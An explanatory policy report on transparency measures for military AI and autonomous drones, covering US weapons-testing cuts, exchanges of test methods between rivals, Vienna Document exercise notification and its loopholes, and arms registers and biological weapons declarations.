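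In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to drop every function that the law did not require. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that redundant work was getting in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. The office had 94 staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and was to keep 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the Pentagon also ended all the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, did for the office.

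The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month and recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

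The office also became less open. By 31 July 2026, all of its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter members of Congress sent to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The lawmakers asked him to restore the reports and explain their removal.

Those annual reports were probably the closest thing any major military had to a regular publication of test results. Foreign readers had good reason to believe them, because the office's job is to find faults in American weapons and a government gains little by inventing them. The Pentagon can still share its rules, including the testing duties in Directive 3000.09, and its engineers can still take part in allied trials. But it has less independent evidence to offer foreign governments that American testers follow those rules.

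### What rivals could exchange

Rivals could start by sharing information that reveals little, then reveal more if the exchange proves useful. The table orders the options from least to most revealing, using the truck-hunting drone as the example.

| What a state shares | Example | What an enemy might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a "failure" | Almost nothing |
| Process descriptions | Engineers retest the drone after every major update | Roughly how quickly the army can change its software |
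| Safety standards | At most one mistaken attack per 1,000 farm trucks | How cautious the drone is likely to be |
| Accident lessons | Low sun made the drone mistake a tractor for an army truck | A weakness that may still exist in older drones |
| Test results | Failure rates for each terrain and type of weather | Where the drone is weak or untested |
| Witnessed trials | Foreign officers watch the drone search a test range | Its speed, height, search pattern and reactions |

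The order is only approximate. A staged demonstration in perfect weather could reveal less than a full set of test results.

Armed forces have reason to exchange definitions, because differences in vocabulary have caused problems. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that Americans and Chinese in one unofficial dialogue misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Where the Americans said "system", the Chinese might say "platform", according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

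In another dialogue, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing chose to publish parallel glossaries instead of agreeing on one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) uses the Pentagon's definition of "reliable", which requires testing within a system's "explicit, well-defined uses". By that definition, a drone meant only for deserts could be reliable without being tested in snow. A Chinese reader who did not know this might think the word covered a much wider range of conditions.

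Brazil has proposed a more formal solution. In March 2024, it suggested to the CCW expert group that states use IEEE 7007, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, as a basis for confidence-building measures. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a new Brazilian paper on the idea. The standard is an ontology, a machine-readable set of definitions that also specifies how the defined things relate to each other. *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding* (Prestes, Sánchez-Pi and Martinez, 2025) explains its main parts: a robot is a kind of "agent", an agent applies a "plan", a plan consists of "actions", and the plan must satisfy "norms".

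For the drone, the plan might be to search a valley and attack army trucks, and one norm would be to spare civilian vehicles. If the drone hit a farm truck, two governments using the standard could at least distinguish a bad plan, such as searching a valley full of farms, from an action that went wrong, such as diving at the wrong vehicle. But the standard has no military terms, and Prestes and colleagues acknowledge that it covers a fairly small set of generic concepts. States would have to add terms for targets, decoys and engagement before using it to compare weapons tests. The standard also does not specify how many failures are acceptable.

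The 22 practices include a list of process descriptions that states should consider publishing. It covers documentation standards, criteria for how rigorous a test must be, and criteria for judging how severe an accident would be. Even Britain falls short of this list because it has withheld its method for rating risks.

Exchanges of this kind have some support in both China and the United States, although it mostly concerns AI in general. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, called for an exchange of evaluation methods and red-teaming practice, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that official talks should remain a modest exchange of technical best practices and should include reliability failures.

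Safety standards are harder to discuss, because a pass mark implies a view about whose lives are at risk. DefenseScoop's report describes a session on acceptable error rates at which a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he was happy with a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied by asking whether the result would be one dead American. He may have been joking, but the choice of standard would greatly change the number of trials needed. Eleven trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 25%, while showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

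The 22 practices require "negligible" error limits for generative AI in weapon control and critical decision support, but avoid this argument by letting each military set the number.

The same unofficial dialogue used a role-play in which a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident. A former American official who took part told DefenseScoop that a state could hope to prove its innocence only if it had already done extensive work on safety and openness. This is a strong argument for exchanging test methods in peacetime, since other states would see an explanation first offered after a death as an excuse.

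The participants also discussed how to investigate such accidents. Neither China nor the United States would let the other lead an inquiry into its forces, so the participants looked for standards that each country could apply itself. One aim was to assure the other side that a faulty weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. Under the 22 practices, which probably came out of this dialogue, governments would agree on which incidents need an investigation, who may see secret information and how much to publish afterwards. A state could follow such rules without handing over its code, but its rival would still have to trust its account of the cause.

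The think tank IAPS recommends that unofficial talks choose topics unlikely to cause "unintended capabilities disclosure", its term for the accidental spread of information about how capable a country's offensive or dual-use AI is. Detailed test results for an armed drone would not meet this criterion, because the same figures show where the drone is safe and where it works.

Marijan (2025), in *Trust by Design?*, is more optimistic about observers and suggests that states could invite foreign experts to a demonstration of a defensive AI system. A defensive system is a sensible choice because a gun that shoots down incoming missiles threatens neighbouring states less than a drone that attacks trucks. The visitors would see how the system behaved on one day, in conditions the host had chosen. They could learn something useful if the host let them choose a few of the conditions, for example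 by sending an unarmed drone towards the gun to see whether it held its fire. The host might well refuse, since the visitors could use such tests to look for weaknesses.

### Whether to help a rival test its weapons

The former official told DefenseScoop that the basic case for helping is that "nobody wants a weapon system to do something it wasn't intended to do". If a badly tested Chinese drone fired on an American ship by mistake, it could kill American sailors and start a war. Better testing in China would make that less likely, so the United States could gain from sharing what it knows about testing. China has the same interest in American drones being well tested.

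The objection to exchanging testing methods is that commanders use weapons more when they trust them. Suppose a rival flies an unreliable drone near a border 100 times a year, and 2% of the flights end in a mistaken attack, or two a year. Advice on testing then halves the rate to 1%. If the rival's commanders gain so much confidence that they fly 300 missions a year, there will be three mistaken attacks. With the error rate halved, accidents fall only if the number of flights less than doubles. In a war, the improved drone would also hit more of its intended targets.

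NATO's documents support part of this objection. In the founding text of its review board, NATO expects responsible practices to make systems safer and more reliable, and expects those systems to give it an advantage over potential adversaries. An alliance that sees good testing as a military advantage has a reason to keep its best methods to itself.

But poor reliability often does not stop a rival from using a weapon, although the objection assumes that it does. One of the drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia, for example, killed three people by mistake. A government willing to accept such errors will probably use its drones about as often with or without foreign advice, so fewer errors would benefit the people below. Advice is riskier when it goes to a cautious rival whose commanders are keeping a weapon in storage because they do not trust it.

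How much a state strengthens a rival's forces also depends on the kind of knowledge it shares. Drones that recognize trucks better in snow will hit fewer farmers and more army trucks, and a state can't give a rival one benefit without the other. Advice on making a drone shut down when it leaves its assigned area improves its ability to hit targets much less, although a commander who trusts the shutdown might send the drone closer to the border. Advice to retest after every update could even slow a rival down.

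Armed forces could reasonably share shutdown methods, retesting procedures and rules for investigating accidents, even with a hostile state, while withholding the data and techniques that improve target recognition. Whether to share red-team methods depends on how specific they are. A general recommendation to use a red team is harmless, but a list of the camouflage patterns that defeated a force's own drone would help a rival improve its drones and hide its trucks.

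## Advance notice of exercises: the Vienna Document

A government that knows how its neighbour tests drones may still not know why several hundred of them have just taken off near the border. European armies have long had this problem with tanks, since troops rehearsing an attack look much like troops about to launch one. To address it, states announce large exercises in advance under the Vienna Document and let foreign officers watch the largest. The document is politically binding on the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), including Russia, the United States and the countries of Central Asia.

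### From Helsinki to Vienna

The first rules were part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Its *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* asked states to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. Notice was voluntary, and the host decided whether to invite observers. For states with territory outside Europe, the request covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of their European borders, so most of the Soviet Union was exempt.

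In Stockholm in 1986, states agreed on much stricter rules, including a right to inspect each other's exercises. Until then, a neighbour had to rely on the host's word for the size of an exercise. The talks had moved slowly until late that summer, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspections on its own soil.

The OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) added a yearly exchange of data on armed forces. States have updated it four times, most recently in 2011, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025).

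| | Notice | An exercise needs notice from | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days, voluntary | 25,000 troops | If the host wishes |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory from 17,000 troops |
| Vienna, 2011 version | 42 days | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces | Compulsory from 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |

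### What the current text requires

A country that plans to exercise 14,000 soldiers next September lists the exercise in a calendar that it sends to the other states by 15 November this year. A month later it sends its annual data, which show where each brigade or regiment is based, how many people serve in it and how many tanks, guns and other major weapons it has. At least 42 days before the exercise starts, the country sends a detailed notice with the purpose, dates, area and forces. Because more than 13,000 troops will take part, it must also invite observers from every other OSCE state.

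The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* explains that an exercise requires notification if it passes any one of the thresholds, and support troops count toward the threshold of 9,000 troops. A lower threshold of 3,000 troops applies to landings by sea, helicopter or parachute.

Other states can check the information they receive in two main ways. They can inspect an area where they suspect an exercise, and the host must let the inspectors in within 36 hours of the request. The inspection can last up to 48 hours, although the host can keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. States can also make evaluation visits to a base to compare a unit with the annual data. A country has to accept only three inspections a year, and the number of evaluation visits it must accept depends on how many units it has, up to a maximum of 15.

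A state that introduces a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the other participating states within a year. The rule covers the types listed in the document, such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft.

The document also lets a state ask for an explanation if it is worried about unusual and militarily significant activity by another state's forces away from their normal bases. The other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the state that asked, that state can call a meeting. This procedure has no minimum number of troops or tanks.

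### Staying below the numbers

Any threshold gives armies a reason to report a number just under it. Zapad is an exercise that Russia holds with Belarus every four years. In 2017 the two countries declared 12,700 troops, 300 short of the number at which they would have had to invite observers. Germany's defence minister expected more than 100,000. Later Western estimates were mostly lower, but still several times the declared figure. Pozirk's *Belarus’ defense minister* reports that Lithuania's foreign minister has said Zapad exercises are always far larger than declared.

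A government can run several drills at once, describe them as separate exercises and keep each below the threshold. The rules make this easy because they count troops together only if they take part in the same activity under a single operational command. A neighbour who suspects that the drills are one exercise would have to show that one headquarters is directing them all, which satellite pictures cannot do.

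Russia makes the same complaint about NATO. In a statement to the OSCE, *Russia's military transparency and NATO countries' provocative military activities*, the Russian diplomat Bushuev (2025) lists exercises in Finland, Germany, Poland and Lithuania that he says shared one concept and involved some 60,000 troops. He also points out that Poland reported about 8,000 troops to the OSCE for its exercise Iron Defender 2025, while a Polish deputy minister told an interviewer that around 30,000 took part. The two figures may measure different things, such as the peak number of soldiers in the field and the total who took part over several weeks, but a Russian officer has no more reason to accept that explanation than a Lithuanian officer has to accept Russia's account of Zapad.

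Snap drills are the other large gap. If commanders have given their own troops no warning, the state can announce the exercise when the troops start moving instead of giving 42 days' notice. It has to invite observers only if the drill lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption exists so that armies can test whether units can respond to an alarm. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap drill of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next day, Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament of Crimea.

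The inspections were of some use in 2014. By October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states in five visits in Russia, according to an encyclopedia article, *Vienna Document*. But inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where they were most needed.

### The weeks before the invasion of February 2022

In January 2022, Russia turned down a Latvian inspection and suspended its part in the Vienna Document, citing the pandemic. Tens of thousands of its troops were then near Ukraine, and more were arriving in Belarus for a joint exercise. On 10 February, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the document's procedure to question Belarus about the exercise. Ukraine questioned Russia the next day. After the 48 hours allowed for a reply, Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had not answered and asked for a meeting.

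The exercise in Belarus was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the troops would stay. Four days later, Russian forces crossed from Belarus towards Kyiv.

The procedure could not stop an invasion that Russia had already decided on, but it did make the silence public, and the announced end date gave other governments something to check. An army that stays past its announced departure date gives its neighbours another reason to worry. By then, however, American officials had been warning of an invasion for weeks, based on intelligence and satellite pictures, so well-informed governments probably learned little from the document.

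### Russia outside the system

The German Federal Foreign Office dates Russia's permanent retreat from the document to March 2022. On 16 January 2023, Russia informed the OSCE by letter that it would not send that year's data on its armed forces. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that Russia blamed Czechia, which had suspended its own obligations towards Russia, and Ukraine, which had refused to take part in the exchange. Russia also ended a 2000 agreement with Finland under which each country granted the other one extra evaluation visit a year, according to *Russia terminates bilateral agreement between Finland and Russia on military evaluation visits* by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs.

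Two years later, the OSCE was still sending Russia reminders. In *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments*, Kravchenko (2025) told the other delegations why Russia refused. He argued that Russian data would go to states that do not follow the rules themselves, and that Western governments had passed information about sites in Russia to a "third party" (clearly Ukraine) that used it for strikes.

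The second reason is stronger because a list of bases and the weapons at them, though reassuring in peacetime, can help an enemy choose targets in a war. The first is weaker because Russia had stopped accepting inspections before it invaded, and some of the Western measures it complains about were responses to the war. Kravchenko is right, though, that the other side no longer applies the document fully. He listed exercises and meetings to which Czechia, Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands had not invited Russian representatives.

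In early December 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, the head of Russia's delegation in Vienna, gave little hope of a return. Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026) reports that she ruled out talks on conventional arms control until the West addressed the root causes of the security crisis. She also doubted that the OSCE should have any role in a future arms control system, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

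### Observers at Zapad 2025

Belarus, unlike Russia, made a show of following the document for the next Zapad, in September 2025. It notified OSCE states of the exercise in 2024, and on 31 July 2025 it sent details and invited observers from all of them, including Ukraine, according to its official website, Belarus.by. It had planned to use about 13,000 troops near the borders of NATO countries. Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that Belarus then halved the number and moved the exercise further inland. Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise* notes that with fewer than 9,000 troops, Belarus no longer had to notify anyone or invite observers, but it did so anyway.

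Bushuev said that the observers included officials from 23 countries, among them Hungary, Türkiye and the United States, and that most NATO and EU members had ignored the invitation. Belarusian diplomats told the Russian news agency TASS that some NATO countries' defence attachés in Minsk had pulled out at the last moment on instructions.

The visitors saw only the Belarusian part of the exercise, which also took place in Russia. Putin visited a training ground in Russia's Nizhny Novgorod region on 16 September and said that 100,000 troops were involved. In *During the strategic exercise Zapad 2025 Russia applied lessons learned in Ukraine*, Lithuania's State Security Department put the total at no more than 30,000 Russian and Belarusian personnel. Putin may have included drills that the department did not regard as part of Zapad, or he may have exaggerated.

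The exercise was smaller than in 2017 and 2021, but the Polish research centre OSW (2025) could not tell whether Russia had chosen to reduce it or had too many troops in Ukraine. It thought Russia might have sent extra troops to Belarus for show. Most NATO states stayed away, so they avoided lending credibility to a partial display but gave up the chance to observe it.

### An exercise with 600 soldiers and 2,000 drones

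Suppose an army assembles 600 soldiers with 2,000 drones 15 kilometres from a neighbour's border. Each drone carries a small warhead and destroys itself on impact. For three days the soldiers launch the drones in waves at dummy vehicles, and the drones select targets themselves within an area an officer has marked on a map.

| | Notice needed from | In this exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 600 |
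| Tanks | 250 | 0 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 0 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 0 |
| Armed drones | No threshold | 2,000 |

The army does not have to give notice of this exercise. If it kept the same ratio of soldiers to drones, it could use almost 30,000 drones before it reached the 9,000 troops that require notice, and about 43,000 before it had to invite observers. An infantry exercise with 9,000 soldiers and no heavy weapons would need 42 days' notice, although it might threaten the neighbour less.

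Counting the drones as aircraft would not trigger a notice. If each of the 2,000 drones flew once, they would exceed the document's figure of 200 flights by aircraft other than helicopters, but that figure only determines whether a notice that is already due must describe the air forces taking part.

The annual data would not reveal much either. They might show that a unit of 600 people exists, but small drones that explode on impact are not on the list of weapons that states must report. For the same reason, the army would not have to demonstrate them.

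The neighbour could still use the two parts of the document that have no threshold. It could ask for an explanation, since 2,000 armed drones near a border are surely militarily significant, and expect an answer within 48 hours. It could also request an inspection, if the host had not already received its annual limit of three. But both procedures are better suited to forces that move slowly. The 600 people could load their drones onto trucks and leave before the inspectors arrived, which an armoured division could not do in 36 hours. The neighbour would also have to detect the exercise itself, which advance notice is meant to make unnecessary.

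### Miotto's proposal

States saw long ago that the thresholds were becoming outdated. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) described a resolution to lower them to fit modern warfare. Germany and 33 other states proposed a modernised document in 2019. Russia rejected it, although the Moscow think tank PIR Center (2022) later published recommendations for reforming the document and adapting it to new technology. The OSCE decides by consensus, and states have not agreed on a full update since 2011. They added a few measures in 2012 and 2013, but the thresholds are still the same.

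Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a way around this. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, accepts that states will not amend the document soon and wants them to apply parts of it to military AI voluntarily. States elsewhere could copy the same measures. (India and Pakistan already have their own agreement on announcing exercises.)

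His starting point is that a neighbour usually cares more about why a drone is at the border than about whether its software works well. States are unlikely to let foreigners inspect their software, and testing it is difficult in any case, so he concentrates on the hardware and what armed forces do with it. His main recommendations are for states to:

- include AI in the information they already exchange on defence plans, such as research budgets, planned weapons and new doctrine, and discuss it at the OSCE's seminar on military doctrine
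- use the document's rules on hazardous incidents when an AI system fails, so that a named contact can quickly tell a neighbour that a drone crossed the border by mistake
- record such incidents, with the place, the weapon and what went wrong, on the network that OSCE states use to send each other notices
- demonstrate new types of weapon that use AI, for example an armoured vehicle that plans its own route, without revealing the software

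The demonstrations would help fill a gap in the CNAS and UNIDIR lists, neither of which had a measure for observers. Starting with voluntary steps, as Miotto proposes, also has a precedent. Between 2013 and 2016, OSCE states adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of doctrine and reports of vulnerabilities, even though cyber weapons are at least as hard to inspect as drones. Miotto cites research which found that even unfriendly states will probably exchange cyber doctrine, but only like-minded ones are open to announcing cyber exercises or letting others watch them.

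The doctrine seminar has limited promise. Russia stayed away in 2021, a year before the invasion of Ukraine, because of what it called the West's unfriendly policies (The Moscow Times, 2021). OSCE states also formally discussed military AI from 2019 to 2021, including whether to update the Vienna Document to cover it. Miotto writes that these discussions have since stopped in the two bodies that hosted them, although talks continue in other formats, mostly among like-minded countries.

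Miotto's plan would not require notice of the exercise with 2,000 drones. He would keep the current notification thresholds, and he considers observers at exercises too intrusive to be realistic. His plan also covers AI only in the kinds of weapon that the document already lists, a list that excludes warships and most small drones. If one of the drones strayed over the border, his incident procedure would help the two governments establish what had happened, but the neighbour would not have known about the swarm beforehand.

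### What could trigger a notice

To catch such an exercise, states would need a new trigger. There are four obvious candidates.

| Trigger | Can outsiders check it? | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uncrewed vehicles | Inspectors can count them; satellites mostly cannot | Split the exercise or leave some drones in their crates |
| Degree of autonomy | No | Say that an operator approves each target |
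| Live weapons | Often, from explosions, craters and closed airspace | Rehearse with dummy warheads |
| Closeness to a border | Yes, by satellite | Use drones with a longer range |

Autonomy would be the worst trigger for advance notice of an exercise, even though it worries neighbouring states most. Observers watching 2,000 drones dive at dummy vehicles could not tell whether people or software had picked the targets, and a state that used China's narrow definition of autonomous weapons would never have to announce anything.

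Counting drones would be closer to how the document treats tanks. States would have to decide which drones to include, because an army that counted every small quadcopter with a camera might have to announce its weekly training. They could count only armed drones, or only those above a certain range. Even then, small drones are easier to hide than tanks, since one truck can hold dozens, so inspectors would probably do better to count launchers, control stations and crews.

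Live fire is easier to detect, and armies often announce it already because they have to warn pilots and ships to keep away. But requiring notice of live fire would produce many notices about routine target practice, and an army could rehearse every step of a surprise attack without setting off a warhead.

Distance from the border is the easiest thing to check. Other countries could see from satellite pictures whether Zapad 2025 had moved inland. But a distance rule is unfair to small countries. All of Lithuania lies within 250 kilometres of either Belarus or the Russian region of Kaliningrad, so under the old Helsinki distance it would have to announce every drone exercise it held, while Russia could avoid announcing its own by moving them deeper into the country. The rule would also miss exercises held farther inland with drones that can fly 1,000 kilometres.

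A combination would probably work best. States could announce any activity that brings more than 200 armed drones or uncrewed vehicles within 100 kilometres of a border, regardless of what their software does or who commands them. The exercise with 2,000 drones would involve ten times that number. If states also had to count all the drones in the same area during the same week together, an army could not avoid the rule by dividing them between ten headquarters, as it can now with troops. These figures are illustrative, and long-range drones would need a separate rule.

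Drone units change their equipment and tactics too quickly for a description six weeks ahead to be useful, but an army usually knows where and when it will train. A week's notice with a place, an end date and a rough number of drones would let the neighbour recognise the exercise when it started and tell if it ran past its end date.

Russia would almost certainly block such a rule at the OSCE, although it pays attention to the subject. In his complaint about NATO's exercises, Bushuev singled out the large-scale use of drones and robotic systems at BALTOPS 2025, a naval exercise in the Baltic. But states can announce their own drone exercises without Russia's consent. Belarus, for example, gave notice of Zapad 2025 even though the exercise was too small to require it.

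## Registers and annual reports that count weapons

OSCE states report yearly figures on their weapons under the Vienna Document, and any country can choose to report such figures to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Register helps track sales of tanks and fighter aircraft, but it doesn't record whether a drone picks its own targets. The yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which describe laboratories and programmes, are probably a better model for AI.

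### What a state files

Much of the equipment that Iraq used to invade Kuwait in August 1990 came from the Soviet Union, China and France. Each supplier knew what it had sold, but no public record showed the total. After the war, Japan and the European Community proposed a register that would reveal such a build-up earlier, and the UN General Assembly created it in December 1991.

The Register has seven categories: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles with their launchers. By 31 May each year, a government reports how many of each it exported and imported in the previous calendar year, and names the country each transfer went to or came from. It can also give model names and report small arms, weapons its forces already hold, and weapons it bought from domestic manufacturers. Reporting is voluntary, and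 every submission is public.

Both sides of a sale can report it, so readers can compare the two reports. Suppose one country reports exporting 12 armed drones and the buyer reports importing 10. Two may have been in transit at the end of the year, or the countries may date transfers differently. If the buyer reports none, it may have put them in another category, or it may be hiding them. The Register has no inspectors to find out, but other governments can at least ask about the specific discrepancy.

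Readers often cannot check a seller's report against the buyer's because one of the two states has not reported. UNODA received 35 reports with exports of major weapons in 2024 and 32 with imports. It still puts the Register's coverage at around 90% of the volume of the world arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. For many sales, readers therefore have only the seller's figure.

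Weapons that never cross a border are a bigger gap. Only five states gave details of purchases from their own industry in 2024. Even a complete report of a country's transfers shows the drones it imports but not those it builds for its own forces. Expert groups have discussed this imbalance between importers and producers since 1994. UNIDIR's *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022) reports that the only change they had recommended by then was a reference form for states that want to report domestic purchases. The countries furthest ahead in military AI build most of their own weapons, so the gap matters more for autonomous drones than it did for Iraq's tanks.

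### How armed drones got their own lines

The 1991 definition of combat aircraft did not mention a pilot, so a government could already report an armed drone as an aircraft. The missile category also included remotely piloted vehicles that could deliver a warhead at least 25 kilometres away. But a reader who saw "12 combat aircraft" could not tell whether they were crewed aircraft or drones.

In 2016, an expert group recommended splitting the aircraft category into crewed aircraft and "unmanned combat aerial vehicles", which covered drones with fixed wings. The 2022 group proposed a similar entry for drones with rotors in the helicopter category. The General Assembly accepted both proposals.

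UNODA's *Armed uncrewed systems* quotes both definitions, which classify a drone by its type of wing and its weapons. A fixed-wing drone belongs in the Register if its makers designed, equipped or modified it to attack with missiles, bombs, guns or "other weapons of destruction". A drone with rotors must also have a built-in system for aiming and fire control, which probably excludes a small quadcopter that drops grenades. Long-range drones that destroy themselves on impact fit the missile category, but it is unclear where a government should report one that flies only 15 kilometres.

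Most uncrewed boats fall outside the Register, which covers warships of 500 tonnes or more, and smaller ones only if they carry missiles or torpedoes with a range of at least 25 kilometres. The explosive boats that Ukraine has used against the Russian fleet weigh about a tonne. In *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom (2025) counted 60 programmes for uncrewed vessels in 17 countries and more than 40 attacks between 2019 and 2024. They put four options for closing the gap to the expert group that met in 2024 and 2025.

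At the opening session, that group's chair, the Argentine diplomat María Jimena Schiaffino, named military AI as a challenge for the Register, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on the continuing operation and relevance* (Ebo, 2024). UNODA informed governments in its *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) that the General Assembly had decided on 1 December 2025 to adapt the Register's scope in line with that year's recommendations. The drone definitions of 2016 and 2022 do not mention autonomy.

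Adding autonomy to the Register would be politically difficult because the expert groups work by consensus. Russia calls the Register a key mechanism for transparency, but it told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was sceptical of attempts to widen its scope. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia complained that some countries had used the Register for other purposes, such as setting the terms of arms embargoes.

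### Who still reports

| Reports filed in | States | Share of UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | More than 120 a year | Over 60% |
| 2022, by the end of August | 40 | 21% |
| 2023 | 75 | 39% |
| 2024 | 69 | 36% |

The 2023 figure is the sum of UNODA's regional counts. The recovery since 2022 partly reflects a change in reporting procedure. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year, and they can now let UNODA count that report as their Register entry. Schiaffino said in December 2024 that participation had reached its lowest level ever, which is hard to reconcile with UNODA's figures unless she meant the years before this arrangement.

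Many governments lack the staff or procedures to collect the data. SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) found that officials in the region had too little time between the request and the deadline, changed jobs often and needed more training. They did not think that the Register's heavier burden on importers undermined its purpose. Some Arab governments have objected that the Register leaves out nuclear weapons, which Israel is widely believed to have. Officials also have little reason to spend time on a form that nobody reads, and Schiaffino has urged countries to make more use of the data.

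The major exporters have mostly kept reporting. The five largest in 2020–2024 were the United States, France, Russia, China and Germany. UNIDIR found that by 2022 all of the top 20 exporters had published export figures through the Register or the Arms Trade Treaty, although only a handful had done so 30 years earlier. The United States and Russia used the Register because they are not parties to the treaty.

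A dispute over another issue can interrupt reporting, as it did with China. The United States listed arms exports to Taiwan in 1996 and 1997, and the Acronym Institute described China's response as fierce. China stopped reporting and did not resume until 2007.

The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its parties to report, but some still fail to do so, and parties may make their reports available only to other parties. In 2026 the treaty's secretariat put the share of restricted reports at 31% and noted that the number was rising again.

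### One drone before and after an update

Suppose a country sells its neighbour 12 fixed-wing drones, each carrying four guided missiles. An operator watches the drones' video and picks every target. The next year the manufacturer releases software that lets the drones choose targets themselves, and the neighbour buys 12 more with that software installed.

| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
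| Register category | Uncrewed combat aircraft, fixed-wing | Uncrewed combat aircraft, fixed-wing |
| Number | 12 | 12 |
| Model | The same | The same |
| Who picks the targets | An operator | The drone |
| Class under US Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |

Both governments could honestly file identical entries for the two shipments of 12 drones. If the buyer then installed the update on the first 12, neither government would have to report it, because no weapon crossed a border. The Register would correctly show 24 drones, but not that all of them could now choose their own targets.

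To fix this, states could mark in another column whether a drone can select targets, but a truthful "no" might be wrong within months, because states report a sale once and the software can change many times after delivery. Comparing the exporter's and importer's reports would also become less useful, because an exporter that sold the drones with the feature switched off could truthfully mark "no", while an importer that had since switched it on could truthfully mark "yes".

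Inspectors could not settle the matter with a measurement, as they have with some missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how a 1987 treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. Experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent measurement for AI, and judge that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept. Even a perfect method would need access to the code, and its findings would hold only until the drone's next update.

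### Declarations about laboratories

Biological weapons are also hard to count. A laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a small sample, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. So in 1986, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to make yearly declarations that describe activities instead of counting weapons. They expanded the declaration forms in 1991.

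By 15 April each year, a government should describe its high-security laboratories, its vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks of disease, its relevant laws and any past weapons programme. The most detailed forms cover defence research. For each main site, the government lists the laboratory floor area, the number of military and civilian staff, the funding sources, the types of microbe studied and the policy on publishing results. The answers help readers judge whether a programme makes sense. For example, if a defence laboratory doubled its staff in a year and stopped publishing, other governments would have reason to ask why.

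Participation in the declarations has risen, while participation in the Register has fallen. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization* (2025) counts a record 113 declarations in 2024, up from 105 the year before and 17 in 1987. About 60% of the parties are therefore willing to fill in a long descriptive form about a sensitive subject. This does not show that states prefer describing programmes to counting weapons, since the declarations belong to a treaty they have joined and the Register does not.

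Governments decide whether the public may read their declarations, and in most years only a minority have allowed it. Outside analysts have long found gaps and inconsistent answers in the declarations. The small UN office that collects them does not check them, and it circulates them in whatever language they arrive in, so few people read some of them.

States can also lie on the forms. The Soviet Union took part from 1987, while it was secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. In its 1992 declaration, Russia admitted that offensive work had continued until that March, but gave little detail. A false count of tanks is easier to expose because satellites can photograph tanks.

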